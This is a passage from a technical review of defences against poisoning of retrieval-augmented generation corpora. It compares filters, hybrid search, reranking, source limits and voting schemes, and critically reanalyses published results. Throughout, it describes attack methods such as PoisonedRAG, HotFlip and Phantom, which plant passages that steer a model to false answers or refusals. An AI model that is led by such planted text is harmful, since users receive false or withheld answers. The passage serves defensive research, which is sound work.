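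The operator could instead screen only the top ten results for each question. If five of the ten are poisoned, the filter removes all five, and in about one such case in 200 it also removes a genuine passage. For an ordinary question, all ten results are genuine, and the filter wrongly removes a passage about 1% of the time. The next result can replace it, and the removed passage stays in the corpus for other questions.

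Screening search results makes each mistake less serious, but it doesn't make flags more reliable. If attackers target one question in 10,000, then 10,000 questions produce about 100 false flags and one real attack. An operator who investigates every flag will still spend nearly all of that time on genuine passages.

When a filter runs also limits what it can measure. A filter that runs at ingestion checks each passage once, without keeping users waiting, but it can't compare the passage with a question that hasn't been asked yet. Running it at query time allows that comparison but delays every answer.

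### Fluency

Perplexity measures how improbable a language model finds a text. For a passage of n tokens w₁, …, wₙ,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log Pr(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁))

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/50, the perplexity is 50. A filter rejects passages whose perplexity is above a threshold. The filter doesn't need the user's question, so it can run at ingestion.

Zou and colleagues calculated perplexity for all the genuine and PoisonedRAG passages in their corpora. Thresholds that caught nearly all the poisoned passages also flagged a large share of the genuine ones. The text of the black-box passages is not unusual, because GPT-4 wrote the false accounts and the attack adds only an ordinary question. The white-box passages were only slightly easier to detect. It is unclear how the researchers obtained these scores, because the model they name, cl100k_base, is a tokeniser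 and doesn't assign probabilities.

Readable poisoned passages can be more fluent than genuine text. In *RAGPart & RAGMask*, Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025) measured perplexity with GPT-2. Documents averaged 143 before poisoning, 100 to 119 with the target question added, and 53 to 74 after a language model had rewritten them to be retrieved. HotFlip's strings raised the average as high as 5,726 on one retriever, but the average stayed below 143 on others.

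*Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports a very different result for white-box PoisonedRAG. A GPT-2 perplexity filter with a threshold of 200 removed at least 99.6% of the poisoned passages from the search results and hardly affected the ranking of genuine ones. This is probably because Kim, Kim and colleagues generated the optimised words from 30 blank placeholders, while Zou and colleagues started from the question itself, which leaves more readable text. A high detection rate for PoisonedRAG can therefore depend on how the testers implemented the attack.

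Ben-Tov and Sharif set their filter's threshold at the highest perplexity of any genuine passage, so that it would have no false positives. The filter still removed ordinary GASLITE passages aimed at the E5 model. But the threshold rules out false positives only among the passages used to set it. A new genuine document could exceed it, especially if it contains program code, tables of part numbers or badly extracted text from a scan.

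### Vector length

A filter can also reject passages whose embeddings have unusually large norms. The calculation is trivial because the index already holds the vectors, and it can run at ingestion. The filter is useful mainly for dot-product retrievers, where a larger norm can raise a passage's rank.

Ben-Tov and Sharif tested this filter on Contriever-MS, again with a threshold that no genuine passage exceeded. The filter removed ordinary GASLITE passages. Attacks adapted to the perplexity and length filters regained part of their success.

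In tests by Kim and colleagues, a length filter removed at least 95% of poisoned passages from the results of a Contriever model trained on MS MARCO, but almost none from DPR's. The filter also removed relevant passages. On HotpotQA without an attack, Contriever's nDCG@10, which measures how well relevant passages rank, fell from 0.604 to 0.383. The filter's threshold was 1.7, close to the average of 1.69 that Li and colleagues measured for genuine passages on another version of Contriever. A higher threshold might have removed as many poisoned passages while keeping more genuine ones.

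### Duplicates

Zou and colleagues filtered out exact duplicates by comparing the passages' SHA-256 hashes, short codes that in practice match only for identical texts. This had no effect on PoisonedRAG, whose passages differ in wording.

Filtering out duplicate passages at ingestion takes little compute and stops an attacker from adding the same passage many times. It can also remove genuine repetition. If every pump manual contains the same warranty clause, keeping one copy preserves the wording but may lose track of which pumps it covers.

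### Position in embedding space

A filter that looks for passages in unusual places in the embedding space may miss poisoned ones, because an attacker tries to place them near the question, where the best genuine answers also lie. Kim and colleagues plotted both groups and found them close to the questions, so they warn that a filter using only the vectors could confuse the two. Hub detection instead looks for passages that are close to unusually many queries, but in Pathak and Sharma's tests it also flagged many natural hubs.

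Another approach is to compare the retrieved passages with one another. TrustRAG, a defence from 2025, clusters them and removes those in a suspiciously dense group. It then has the language model combine its own knowledge with the remaining passages. When Kim and colleagues tested TrustRAG with DPR, it cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 72.5–89.5% to 11.5–16.5%. Without an attack, however, the share of correct answers on Natural Questions fell from 59.5% to 36%. The second step may cause part of this loss. Clustering could also reject genuine passages that closely agree, such as a warranty clause repeated in ten manuals.

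### Dependence on a few words

An optimised passage often matches a question because of a few words, while the rest of its text has little to do with the subject. A defence can test for this by changing the question or the passage and measuring how much the match weakens.

Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 write five paraphrases of each target question and searched with those instead of the original. PoisonedRAG's success rate fell by 4 to 12 percentage points, to between 79% and 93%. Its passages give an answer to the question, so they remain relevant to a paraphrase.

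Pathmanathan and colleagues changed the passages instead. Their first defence, RAGPart, splits each document into five fragments at ingestion and embeds them separately. It then averages the vectors in every combination of three fragments, which gives ten vectors per document and ten indexes. At query time, the system searches all ten indexes and keeps the documents that appear most often in the results.

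Suppose an attacker's optimised words are all in one fragment, which scores 0.9 against the question, while the document's other four fragments score 0.1. Six of the ten possible combinations of three fragments include the poisoned one, and each of those has an average score of 0.37. The other four average 0.1. A genuine document that scores 0.6 in every fragment outranks the poisoned document in all ten indexes. But a genuine document with the answer in only one fragment loses rank in the same way.

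RAGMask works at query time. It retrieves more documents than the pipeline needs, hides one short segment of a document at a time and recalculates the document's similarity to the question:

delete the segment if similarity before − similarity after ≥ δ

where δ is a threshold. The retriever then ranks the documents again without the deleted segments. For 20 documents of 200 tokens and segments of ten tokens, this takes 400 extra embeddings per question.

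Pathmanathan and colleagues tested both defences on Natural Questions and on FiQA, a financial collection of 57,638 documents. For each of 512 queries, they poisoned three irrelevant documents so that the retriever would return them. The four attacks were two versions of HotFlip, copying the question, and rewriting the document with a trained language model. The table gives the results on Natural Questions. "Relevant" is the share of queries for which, without an attack, the retriever returned at least one relevant document. "Poisoned" is the share for which it returned at least one poisoned document, as a range over the four attacks.

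| Retriever | Relevant, no defence | Relevant, RAGPart | Relevant, RAGMask | Poisoned, no defence | Poisoned, RAGPart | Poisoned, RAGMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 78% | 54% | 69% | 78–91% | 0–6% | 4–9% |
| ANCE | 55% | 18% | 35% | 45–79% | 0–3% | 4–8% |
| Multilingual E5 | 94% | 76% | 80% | 15–81% | 0–8% | 1–9% |
| GTE-large | 69% | 49% | 59% | 10–70% | 0–5% | 1–7% |

Both defences removed most of the poison, but they also reduced the retrieval rate for relevant documents, RAGPart by 18 to 37 percentage points and RAGMask by 9 to 20. Pathmanathan and colleagues call this loss minimal, which doesn't fit these results. RAGMask's losses probably occur partly because genuine documents can also depend on a few words for their match. If the word "warranty" accounts for most of a help page's match with a warranty question, RAGMask may delete that word.

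The two RAGMask results may come from different settings, because the paper gives a segment length of one token for the relevant documents and ten for the attacks. Separate tests on FiQA measured both results with the same settings. With 25-token segments and a δ of 0.05, the share of queries that returned a relevant document fell only from 74% to 71%, while the share that returned a poisoned one fell from 95% to 9%. RAGMask may therefore interfere less with the retrieval of relevant documents than the main results suggest, though the researchers did not test attacks adapted to it.

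### GMTP

GMTP, the defence that Kim and colleagues propose, checks whether the words responsible for a match are also improbable in their context. It runs on the retrieved passages at query time. Let e_t be the vector of token t in passage p. GMTP first calculates

influence of t = ‖gradient of sim(f(q), g(p)) with respect to e_t‖

GMTP measures how strongly a passage's retrieval score responds to a small change in each token's vector. Among the tokens with above-average influence, it selects up to ten of the most influential and hides each in turn. BERT, a small language model trained to fill gaps in text, estimates the probability of each hidden token. GMTP averages the five lowest probabilities and rejects the passage if the average is too low.

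Kim and colleagues set the threshold at a tenth of the average score for 1,000 genuine pairs of questions and relevant passages, which is about 2% on Natural Questions with DPR. In that setting, genuine passages averaged 17% to 30%, while poisoned ones averaged no more than 0.03%.

GMTP was compared with the perplexity and length filters on 200 questions from each of Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO. The attacks were white-box PoisonedRAG, Phantom and AdvDecoding. The last two target any question mentioning the iPhone and try to make the model refuse to answer. AdvDecoding produces more natural text than Phantom. The table shows the share of retrieved poisoned passages that each filter removed, as a range over the three datasets.

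| Attack and retriever | Perplexity | Vector length | GMTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, DPR | 99.6–100% | 0.1–1.9% | 99.9–100% |
| PoisonedRAG, Contriever | 99.8–100% | 100% | 98.7–99.4% |
| Phantom, DPR | 100% | −2.8–13.4% | 100% |
| Phantom, Contriever | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AdvDecoding, DPR | 21–62% | −2.3–0% | 100% |
| AdvDecoding, Contriever | 2–87% | 95–100% | 97–100% |

A negative rate is possible because the system replaces each rejected passage with the next search result, which may also be poisoned.

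GMTP reduced PoisonedRAG's attack success rate from 69.5–89.5% to 3.5–9.5%. Its advantage over perplexity is clearest on AdvDecoding, where the text as a whole reads more naturally but the words that raise its rank are still improbable.

Without an attack, GMTP wrongly rejected 3.9% to 5.1% of genuine passages. If these errors were independent, between 33% and 41% of questions would lose at least one of their ten results. The errors seem to affect the most useful passages. On MS MARCO with Contriever, nDCG@10 fell by a quarter, from 0.515 to 0.386, and the share of correct answers fell from 71% to 59.5%. Kim and colleagues note that relevant passages can contain rare but important words. In the pump manufacturer's corpus, a passage might match because of an exact model number that BERT would never predict.

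GMTP also relies on the attacker having optimised the text. Kim and colleagues expect it to struggle with ordinary false statements, which they did not test. Pathmanathan and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for their defences. In their example, a genuine document places Mount Everest between Nepal and Tibet, and a false one places it in Spain. Both are about the mountain's location, so the retriever has no basis for rejecting the false one.

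### Agreement with other evidence

A passage that places Everest in Spain does, however, disagree with other sources. A filter can compare it with the other retrieved passages or with what a language model already knows. Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, combine both comparisons with a test for copied questions. TRIS runs at query time on the top 50 results and has three checks:

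- The clustering check embeds the results with a second model, MiniLM, sorts them into three clusters and keeps only the largest.
- The overlap check compares the question with the opening words of each passage and rejects the passage if they are nearly the same.
- The consistency check has a language model answer the question from memory, then judge each passage separately. It rejects a passage that strongly contradicts the remembered answer, unless there is evidence that the facts have changed. If the model is unsure, the passage stays.

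By default, TRIS runs the consistency check only when the other two checks disagree. Bin Munir and colleagues tested this version on 100 questions per dataset, with five black-box PoisonedRAG passages for each question. They used Contriever as the retriever and GPT-3.5-turbo to write the answers.

| Dataset | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, TRIS | Correct answers, no attack | Correct answers, attack without defence | Correct answers, attack with TRIS |
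|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 67% | 3% | 76% | 33% | 74% |
| HotpotQA | 87% | 14% | 74% | 13% | 58% |
| MS MARCO | 64% | 4% | 82% | 32% | 76% |

Most of this improvement comes from the overlap check. On Natural Questions, that check alone reduced the attack's success to 4%, while clustering alone reduced it to 33%. Black-box PoisonedRAG copies the question into each passage, so the overall result mainly shows that TRIS detects this one technique. The overlap check could also reject a genuine help page that opens with "How long is the warranty on the pump?" and then answers the question. Datasets that are mostly encyclopaedia and web passages may contain few such pages.

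White-box PoisonedRAG had a success rate of 53% on Natural Questions against clustering and overlap together, and 27.8% against clustering with the consistency check on every passage. Against an attack adapted to TRIS, adding the consistency check lowered the success rate from 32% to 15% and raised the share of correct answers from 43% to 61%. The check took 16 to 19 seconds per question.

Bin Munir and colleagues don't report an overall false-positive rate, but their figures for the adapted attack allow an estimate. On Natural Questions, the clustering check rejected an average of 17 of the 50 retrieved passages. About half of the five poisoned passages remained, so 14 or 15 of the rejected passages must have been genuine, or about a third of the 45 genuine passages. The estimate for HotpotQA is 27%. Belonging to a smaller cluster is therefore only weak evidence that a passage is poisoned.

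Such losses matter less when 50 results contain several passages that can answer the question. On Natural Questions, the system with TRIS answered almost as many questions correctly under attack as an undefended system did when it was not attacked. On HotpotQA, where an answer needs facts from several documents, it scored 16 points lower. Bin Munir and colleagues attribute this gap to the consistency check, but the loss of genuine passages during clustering could also explain part of it.

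TRIS failed when the system retrieved only five passages, and the attack succeeded for 85% to 93% of questions. With ten or more passages, the attack succeeded for 3% to 4%. Bin Munir and colleagues attribute the failure to unreliable clustering of so few results. TRIS's fallback could also explain it, because TRIS gives the model the unfiltered results if it rejects every passage. If all five retrieved passages were poisoned, detecting them correctly would trigger this fallback and send them all to the model.

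Clustering by embedding is also better at detecting whether passages share a subject than whether they agree on the facts. "The warranty lasts two years" and "the warranty lasts ten years" would normally have very similar vectors. Bin Munir and colleagues trace most of the attacks that still succeed on HotpotQA to passages that resemble a genuine Wikipedia article except for the answer. None of the three checks rejected the example they examined.

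The consistency check depends on the language model's memory, although developers use RAG partly because that memory is out of date. In a test with ten questions about events after the model's training, the check wrongly rejected none of 50 genuine passages, because the model had no answer to compare them with. The test didn't cover facts that have changed since training, which would be harder because the model remembers the old answer and a correct new passage contradicts it. The researchers also didn't test the check against CorruptRAG, whose passages explain away the correct answer.

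TRIS is not clearly better than earlier defences. Attacks on TrustRAG, without its optional language-model check, succeeded 2% of the time on Natural Questions, 11% on HotpotQA and 20% on MS MARCO. Bin Munir and colleagues regard differences of up to three points as noise, so only the MS MARCO result clearly favours TRIS. They also searched subsets of the corpora, and say that testing on full collections is the most pressing next step for measuring false positives.

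### Tracing a wrong answer after the event

An operator can also start from a wrong answer and look for the passage that caused it. Suppose a customer complains that the pump assistant promised a ten-year warranty. If the operator has a record of the 20 passages in the prompt, they can search those instead of a million.

An operator can test a chunk by removing it and asking the question again. If the answer changes, the chunk probably contributed to it. But if five poisoned chunks all support the same false answer, removing any one of them may not change the output. The operator can then give the model each chunk on its own and see which ones produce the false answer. This second test should expose PoisonedRAG's passages, because the attacker selects passages that produce the chosen answer when the model reads them alone. Either test takes 20 runs for 20 chunks, or more if the operator repeats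 runs to allow for variation in the model's output.

A chunk that produces the wrong answer may not be malicious, since it could come from an old manual or contain an employee's typo. To find out, the operator has to compare the claim with a trusted source outside the corpus and check who added the document and when. Zou and colleagues consider it impractical to check retrieved texts by hand after every error, because errors have many other causes. Automated tests would reduce this work by selecting the chunks that a person should check.

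Tracing is harder when an attack has displaced genuine text and the model replies that it has no information, because no chunk in the prompt supports a false answer. If context assembly stops at the first chunk that doesn't fit, the chunk responsible may not even be in the prompt. The operator therefore also needs a record of the ranked search results from before context assembly, and can remove suspicious ones to see whether the correct answer returns.

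After finding a poisoned document, the operator can check the same contributor's other documents and search the records for other questions that retrieved the poisoned one. Removing the document prevents further harm from it, but the investigation starts only if someone notices a wrong answer.

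## Can retrieval and context assembly tolerate poisoned passages?

A pipeline can tolerate a few poisoned passages if a larger number of genuine ones reach the model and agree on the answer. In tests with one poisoned passage among ten, a defence that relies on such agreement cut the PoisonedRAG attack's average success rate from 43% to 6%. Such defences fail when flooding leaves the genuine passages in the minority. Limits on who can write to the corpus and how much space one source can take make flooding harder, but researchers have tested these limits much less.

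### Write permissions and provenance

OWASP advises operators to accept data only from trusted and verified sources and to validate documents before adding them. It also recommends dividing the vector database between groups of users, reviewing datasets before combining them, tagging their contents and keeping retrieval logs that nobody can alter. It suggests using text extraction tools that ignore formatting to catch hidden text.

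OWASP presents dividing the database as protection against data leaks, but it can also limit poisoning. The pump manufacturer could index its manuals, which only staff can edit, separately from closed support tickets, which contain customers' own words. If it reserved seven of every ten places for manuals, an attacker's tickets could fill at most three, however many the attacker filed. The system would need a record of each chunk's provenance, meaning who supplied the document and when.

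OWASP gives no measurements of how well its advice works. Pereira, Maia and colleagues tested something close to a trusted index in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (2026). They compared 432 configurations of a RAG system on questions from HotpotQA and MS MARCO. Some configurations searched two copies of the same collection, with poison in one or both. On average, adding a clean copy pushed the poisoned passage down 1.7 places in the ranking, and poisoning the second copy as well moved it back up 1.6. With two copies, every genuine passage competed twice, so a pipeline that removes duplicates might lose this benefit.

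Write permissions don't prevent poisoning by an employee with access or by someone who has stolen an employee's account. They also help little when an application is meant to search text written by outsiders, such as emails or web pages.

### Embedding models that are harder to attack

Cosine scoring removes the advantage of long vectors, but the GASLITE results show that cosine models can still be easy to attack. Changing the embedding model also requires re-embedding the whole corpus.

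Developers can instead train a retriever on examples of the attack. Li, Lupart and colleagues took 7,000 pairs of queries and relevant passages from MS MARCO and used their own attack to write one poisoned imitation of each passage. They then trained SimLM further, using the imitations as examples of what not to retrieve. The attack's success rate fell on all six datasets, by an average of 7.9% in relative terms. Average nDCG@10, a measure of ranking quality, rose slightly, by 0.002.

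This is a small gain. An attack counts as successful if the poisoned passage outranks at least one relevant passage, which happened for 41.7% of Natural Questions queries before the extra training. A fall of 7.9% would bring that rate to about 38%. Li, Lupart and colleagues call the experiment preliminary, and they tested only their own attack.

### Combining keyword and vector search

A passage with optimised words may be close to a question in the embedding space but share few words with it. A hybrid search, which combines vector and keyword scores, can push such a passage down. For query q and passage p,

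score(q, p) = α · v(q, p) + (1 − α) · b(q, p)

where v is the vector score and b is the BM25 score, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1 for each query. With α at 0.5, a meaningless string that scores 1 on vectors and 0 on keywords gets 0.5. A genuine passage that scores 0.8 on both gets 0.8 and outranks it. But a poisoned passage that copies the question might score 0.9 and 1, for a total of 0.95.

In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) tested hybrid search against an attack that plants two documents designed to work together. The table shows how often both documents reached the top five. The hybrid results were the same at all three values of α (0.3, 0.5 and 0.7).

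| What the attacker optimised for | Corpus | Vector search | Hybrid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors | 67,941 questions and answers on security | 38% | 0% |
| Vectors | Sample of 2,000 Wikipedia articles | 100% | 100% |
| Vectors and keywords | Sample of 2,000 questions and answers on security | – | 100% |

Thornton concludes that hybrid search eliminates attacks optimised only for vectors and that attacks on both scores succeed 20% to 44% of the time. These conclusions depend on a stricter definition of success, which also requires the planted documents to stay out of the results for most ordinary queries. An attacker who wants to displace genuine text may not care about that. Judged by retrieval alone, hybrid search stopped the attack only on the largest corpus. The two small samples contain fewer genuine documents to compete with the planted ones, so the effect of the attack can't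 be separated from that of corpus size. Thornton also didn't measure how hybrid search affects the ranking of genuine documents.

Keyword search can even help an attacker whose passages repeat the question. Pereira and colleagues used poisoned passages that open with the question and a false answer. Switching from BM25, a keyword search method, to a vector retriever lowered the share of queries that returned a poisoned passage by 4 percentage points, and switching to a retriever that follows links between related documents lowered it by 17. Hybrid search is therefore a better defence against strings generated by HotFlip than against the copied questions in PoisonedRAG.

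### Reranking

A reranker can remove passages that resemble the question without answering it, although CRCP showed that an attacker who plans for reranking can get past it. Rerankers are not necessarily harder to fool than retrievers. Li, Lupart and colleagues took passages written to attack SimLM and tested them on four other models. In nearly every comparison, the passages succeeded less often on DPR, an ordinary retriever, than on SimLM's own reranker. One likely reason is that SimLM has more in common with its reranker than with DPR. RankLLaMA, a reranker built on a large language model, was also fairly resistant.

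*ProGRank* (2026) proposes a reranking step to defend against poisoning. It adjusts passage scores using signals from the retriever and leaves the text unchanged, so unlike RAGMask, it can't delete an important word from a genuine passage.

Reranking also takes time, since 150 candidates mean 150 question-passage pairs to read for each question.

### Limits on each chunk and each source

In the earlier example with a 4,000-token budget, limiting every chunk to 500 tokens stopped one long chunk from displacing the others. Limiting the number of chunks per source similarly stops one source from displacing the others with many chunks. If each source can supply at most s of the k chunks, an attacker needs at least k/s sources to supply them all. With ten chunks and a limit of two per source, the attacker needs at least five sources.

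The protection depends on what counts as a source. If each document counts as one, an attacker can create five sources by filing five tickets. If each account or website counts as one, the attacker needs five of those instead. Identifying the people behind the accounts would give more protection but would require better provenance records.

A source limit also removes useful text. If a manual explains the warranty in four chunks, a limit of two drops half the explanation. This matters most for questions that only the manual can answer.

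### Selecting passages that differ

Context assembly can also favour passages that differ from those it has already chosen. The usual rule, maximal marginal relevance, selects passages one at a time. At each step it takes the passage i with the highest value of

λ · relevance(i) − (1 − λ) · (i's highest similarity to any passage already chosen)

Bala set λ to 0.7. Suppose the system has already chosen a poisoned passage, and three candidates remain:

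| Candidate | Relevance | Similarity to the chosen passage | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the poisoned passage | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.33 |
| Genuine passage | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.38 |
| The same false claim in different words | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.42 |

The genuine passage ranks above the copy but below the reworded claim. With λ at 0.7, a poisoned passage that leads by 0.1 in relevance is selected over the genuine passage unless its similarity to the text already chosen is more than 0.23 higher. The separately written accounts in PoisonedRAG may differ enough to avoid this penalty.

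Selecting for diversity can also count against genuine passages that agree. If the system first chooses a page that gives the correct warranty period, it then penalises a second page that gives the same period, and a poisoned passage with a different one may take its place. Diversity selection is therefore poorly suited to defences that count how many passages support an answer.

### Packing as budgeted selection

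Bala treats packing as a problem of choosing the best set of snippets that fits the evidence budget. He didn't design the method to resist attackers, but parts of it would affect them. For a set S and a budget of B tokens, the method tries to maximise

F(S) = 1.0 · Rel(S) + 0.5 · QueryCov(S) + 0.4 · Repr(S) + 0.3 · Div(S), with length(S) ≤ B

- Rel is the snippets' total relevance, measured by the words they share with the question.
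- QueryCov measures how many of the question's content words appear in the set.
- Repr measures how well the set represents all the candidates, with a cap that stops near-copies from adding to it indefinitely.
- Div rewards sets that draw on several documents. It adds up the square root of the relevance taken from each one.

The square root makes Div a soft limit on how much each document can contribute. Before rescaling, four snippets with a relevance of 1 together contribute √4 = 2 if they come from one document and 4 if they come from four. Because the limit applies to documents rather than authors, an attacker can avoid it by spreading the text over several documents.

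The method repeatedly adds the snippet with the largest gain in F per token. If the single best snippet scores higher alone than the whole set, the method returns that snippet instead. Dividing by length penalizes long chunks. In the 4,000-token example, the 3,600-token poisoned chunk would have to add more than 7.2 times as much value as a 500-token genuine chunk to be chosen first. If the five genuine chunks went in first, the poisoned chunk would no longer fit. But a short false account that copies the question would do well, because it covers all the question's words in few tokens.

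In Bala's HotpotQA tests, this method had an F1 score of 0.451, compared with 0.400 for simple packing and 0.429 for a simpler hand-tuned rule. Its advantage over that rule did not hold in most other settings. Better packing can therefore improve answers under ordinary conditions, but its performance under attack is untested.

### A vote over ten passages

When a model reads all the passages together, one persuasive passage can influence how it treats the rest. Reading them separately prevents this. In a simplified version, the model answers the question once from each of ten passages, and the most common answer wins. Suppose eight passages support the right answer, one supports a wrong answer, and one is irrelevant, so the model abstains on that one. An attacker then replaces some of the eight with poisoned passages that support the same wrong answer.

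| Supporters replaced | Votes for the right answer | Votes for the wrong answer | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

Each replacement takes a vote from the right answer and gives one to the wrong answer. If a passages support the right answer, b support the wrong one, and the attacker replaces x supporters, the right answer wins as long as

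a − x > b + x, or x < (a − b) / 2

Here (a − b) / 2 is 3.5, so whatever text the poisoned passages contain, the right answer survives any three replacements but may not survive four. Flooding can exceed this limit. PoisonedRAG adds five passages per question, and if all five replaced passages that support the right answer, the wrong answer would win by six votes to three.

Irrelevant passages produce only abstentions, so they don't help outvote poisoned ones. If three of ten passages support the right answer and the rest are irrelevant, an attacker can win by two votes to one by replacing two of those three.

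### RobustRAG

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, introduced this approach for free-text answers, under the name RobustRAG. A simple vote doesn't work well for free text, because it would count "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" as different answers. RobustRAG's keyword version instead works as follows:

1. Divide the retrieved passages into separate groups, which can contain just one passage each.
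2. Have the model answer from each group alone, or say that it doesn't know.
3. Extract the keywords from each answer and count how many answers contain each one.
4. Discard keywords that appear in too few answers.
5. Have the model answer the question from the remaining keywords, without the passages.

Each answer adds at most one to a keyword's count, however often it repeats the word. With one passage per group, k′ poisoned passages can therefore raise any count by at most k′.

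A second version is meant for longer answers. At each step, it adds up the probabilities of each possible next token across the groups. If the top token leads by a large enough margin, the system uses it. Otherwise, it uses the token that the model would choose without any passages.

To prove that an answer is safe, Xiang and colleagues work out which keywords will always pass the threshold, which can never pass, and which the attacker could cause to pass or fail. They then generate an answer for every possible combination of keywords and take the worst one. The guarantee covers an attacker who knows the whole system and can choose the content and rank of up to k′ passages. It applies to each question separately, and Xiang and colleagues note that it can be achieved only when useful genuine passages outnumber malicious ones.

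On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for ordinary RAG. Xiang and colleagues could certify a correct answer under attack for 38% of the questions. RobustRAG may also answer some of the others correctly, but without a guarantee. The tests mainly covered one malicious passage among ten.

Larger groups give the model more evidence for each answer but leave fewer answers to compare, and one poisoned passage can spoil its whole group. Small groups make it harder to answer questions that require facts from several documents. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) later found that, without an attack, RobustRAG's accuracy was 16 to 21 percentage points below ordinary RAG's on HotpotQA and 6 to 11 points below on Natural Questions. With ten groups, the keyword version also needs 11 model calls per question,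 though the first ten can run at the same time.

### ReliabilityRAG

Reducing answers to keywords loses information. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses answers from individual passages only to choose which passages the model will read together. The model first answers from each passage alone, and the system drops passages that yield no answer. A smaller model then checks every pair of answers for contradictions, up to 45 checks for ten passages. The system keeps the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict one another. If two sets are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked passages.

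If the contradiction checks were perfect and genuine answers never conflicted, this would keep exactly the genuine passages whenever poison made up less than half of the total. Shen and colleagues also prove that with imperfect checks, the chance of letting a malicious passage through shrinks exponentially as the number of passages grows, provided that at most a fifth are malicious and the error rates are below certain limits. The theorem doesn't give a specific probability for ten passages. If two of the ten are malicious, it requires the checker to find false contradictions in fewer than 6.25% of pairs of genuine answers. The checker's overall error rate on a standard test was about 9%, but that includes other kinds of mistake.

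The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini when one of ten passages contains malicious instructions. The Natural Questions figures are the share of correct answers, and the biography figures are quality scores out of 100 given by GPT-4o.

| Test | Ordinary RAG | RobustRAG | ReliabilityRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, no attack | 66.6% | 60.4% | 66.0% |
| Natural Questions, malicious passage ranked first | 31.2% | 57.6% | 59.6% |
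| Natural Questions, malicious passage ranked tenth | 41.0% | 59.4% | 65.4% |
| Biographies, no attack | 81.0 | 61.2 | 80.1 |
| Biographies, malicious passage ranked first | 65.6 | 60.4 | 77.9 |
| Biographies, malicious passage ranked tenth | 9.8 | 61.4 | 79.0 |

ReliabilityRAG avoids most of RobustRAG's loss of quality on long answers, but it can make matters worse when passages supporting the wrong answer outnumber the correct ones. In the voting example with four replacements, the five wrong passages form the largest consistent set, so the system would discard the four correct passages and show the model only the wrong ones.

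Preferring higher-ranked passages also depends on high ranks being hard for an attacker to reach. Shen and colleagues are considering web search, where companies have spent decades fighting manipulation. In a plain vector search, embedding-space manipulation can rank a poisoned passage first, and the preference would then break any tie in its favor.

A second version, which handles 50 passages, relies more on rank. It draws 20 random samples of two passages each, generates an answer from each sample, and looks for the largest consistent set of answers. Each passage is 10% less likely to be drawn than the one ranked above it. If poisoned passages held the top five ranks, they would make up a tenth of the passages, but about 13 of the 20 samples would contain at least one of them. Shen and colleagues report good results with up to 40% of the passages malicious, but in that test the malicious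 passages had the lowest ranks and every genuine passage was relevant.

### RAGSentinel

Quan and colleagues' defence, RAGSentinel, filters passages without needing a separate answer for each one. A second, smaller model reads the question alone and then with each passage, and the system records how each passage shifts that model's internal state, a long vector of numbers. The system limits unusually large shifts and subtracts the average shift, which mostly reflects the shared topic. It then finds the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the shifts, and keeps the passages whose shifts are closest to it, up to half of the total. The main language model answers from these passages.

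For ten passages, this takes 11 runs of the smaller model and one call to the main model. Quan and colleagues report that the method is three times as fast as RobustRAG. *GuardRAG* (2026) also examines the retrieved passages as a group without extra calls to the language model.

Quan and colleagues prove that RAGSentinel keeps only genuine passages if three assumptions and some further conditions hold. The three assumptions are that poisoned passages make up less than half of the total, genuine passages produce similar shifts, and poisoned ones produce clearly different shifts. Unlike RobustRAG's guarantee, this one depends on the content of the poisoned passages, and an operator can't check the conditions without knowing which passages are poisoned.

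The theorem's conditions are also strict. After the system subtracts the average, the ten shifts add up to zero, so if one passage is poisoned, the average of the nine genuine shifts is a ninth as long as the poisoned shift. The theorem requires this average to be more than 1.25 times the largest distance between two genuine shifts. This means no two genuine shifts can differ by more than about 9% of the poisoned shift's length. Shifts for genuine passages with different details may well differ by more, so the measured results are a better guide than the theorem.

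Quan and colleagues tested 100 questions from each of three datasets on three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One of the ten retrieved passages came from black-box PoisonedRAG. These are averages over the nine combinations of dataset and model:

| Defence | Correct without an attack | Correct under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 50% | 43% |
| RobustRAG | 67% | 68% | 16% |
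| TrustRAG | 74% | 73% | 16% |
| RAGSentinel | 70% | 67% | 6% |

RAGSentinel was the best at preventing the attacker's answer, but TrustRAG gave more correct answers both with and without the attack. Discarding at least half of the passages probably explains part of this difference. RAGSentinel's loss of accuracy without an attack varied widely. It lost none on MS MARCO with Mistral-7B, but 15 percentage points on HotpotQA with Llama-3.1-8B.

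RAGSentinel's protection weakened as the number of poisoned passages grew. When two of the ten passages were poisoned, the attack succeeded for less than 14% of questions. With four or more, the attack succeeded more often than the system answered correctly, even though four is still a minority. With five, only 31% of answers on Natural Questions were correct. The tests also assume that the attacker can't query the smaller model. RAGSentinel uses a public model by default, so an attacker who guessed the model could run it.

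### When only one source holds the answer

The designs limit different kinds of displacement, and they also differ in how they treat a fact that appears in only one genuine passage.

| Design | What it limits | Main cost | If one genuine passage holds the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write permissions and separate indexes | Poison from people without access, by number or length | Less use of outsiders' text | Protects it if it is in the trusted index |
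| Harder embedding model | Passages that rank highly through optimised words | Embedding the corpus again, and any retraining | Helps it only against optimised poison |
| Hybrid search | Optimised text that lacks the question's words | A second index | Helps if it uses the question's words |
| Reranking | Text that doesn't seem to answer the question | Reading every candidate with the question | May still rank below a false answer |
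| Limit per chunk | One very long chunk | Shortened genuine chunks | May cut off the answer |
| Limit per source | Many chunks from one source | Fewer chunks from a useful document | Leaves room for it |
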